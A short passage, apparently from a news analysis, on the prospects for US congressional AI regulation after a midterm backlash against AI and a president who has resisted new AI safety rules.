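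Congress might act on the moderate version first. Johnson notes that the midterm elections in November reflected a broad backlash against AI, and that the Democratic leader in the House said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a new majority. A bill would still have to get past a president who has resisted new AI safety rules.
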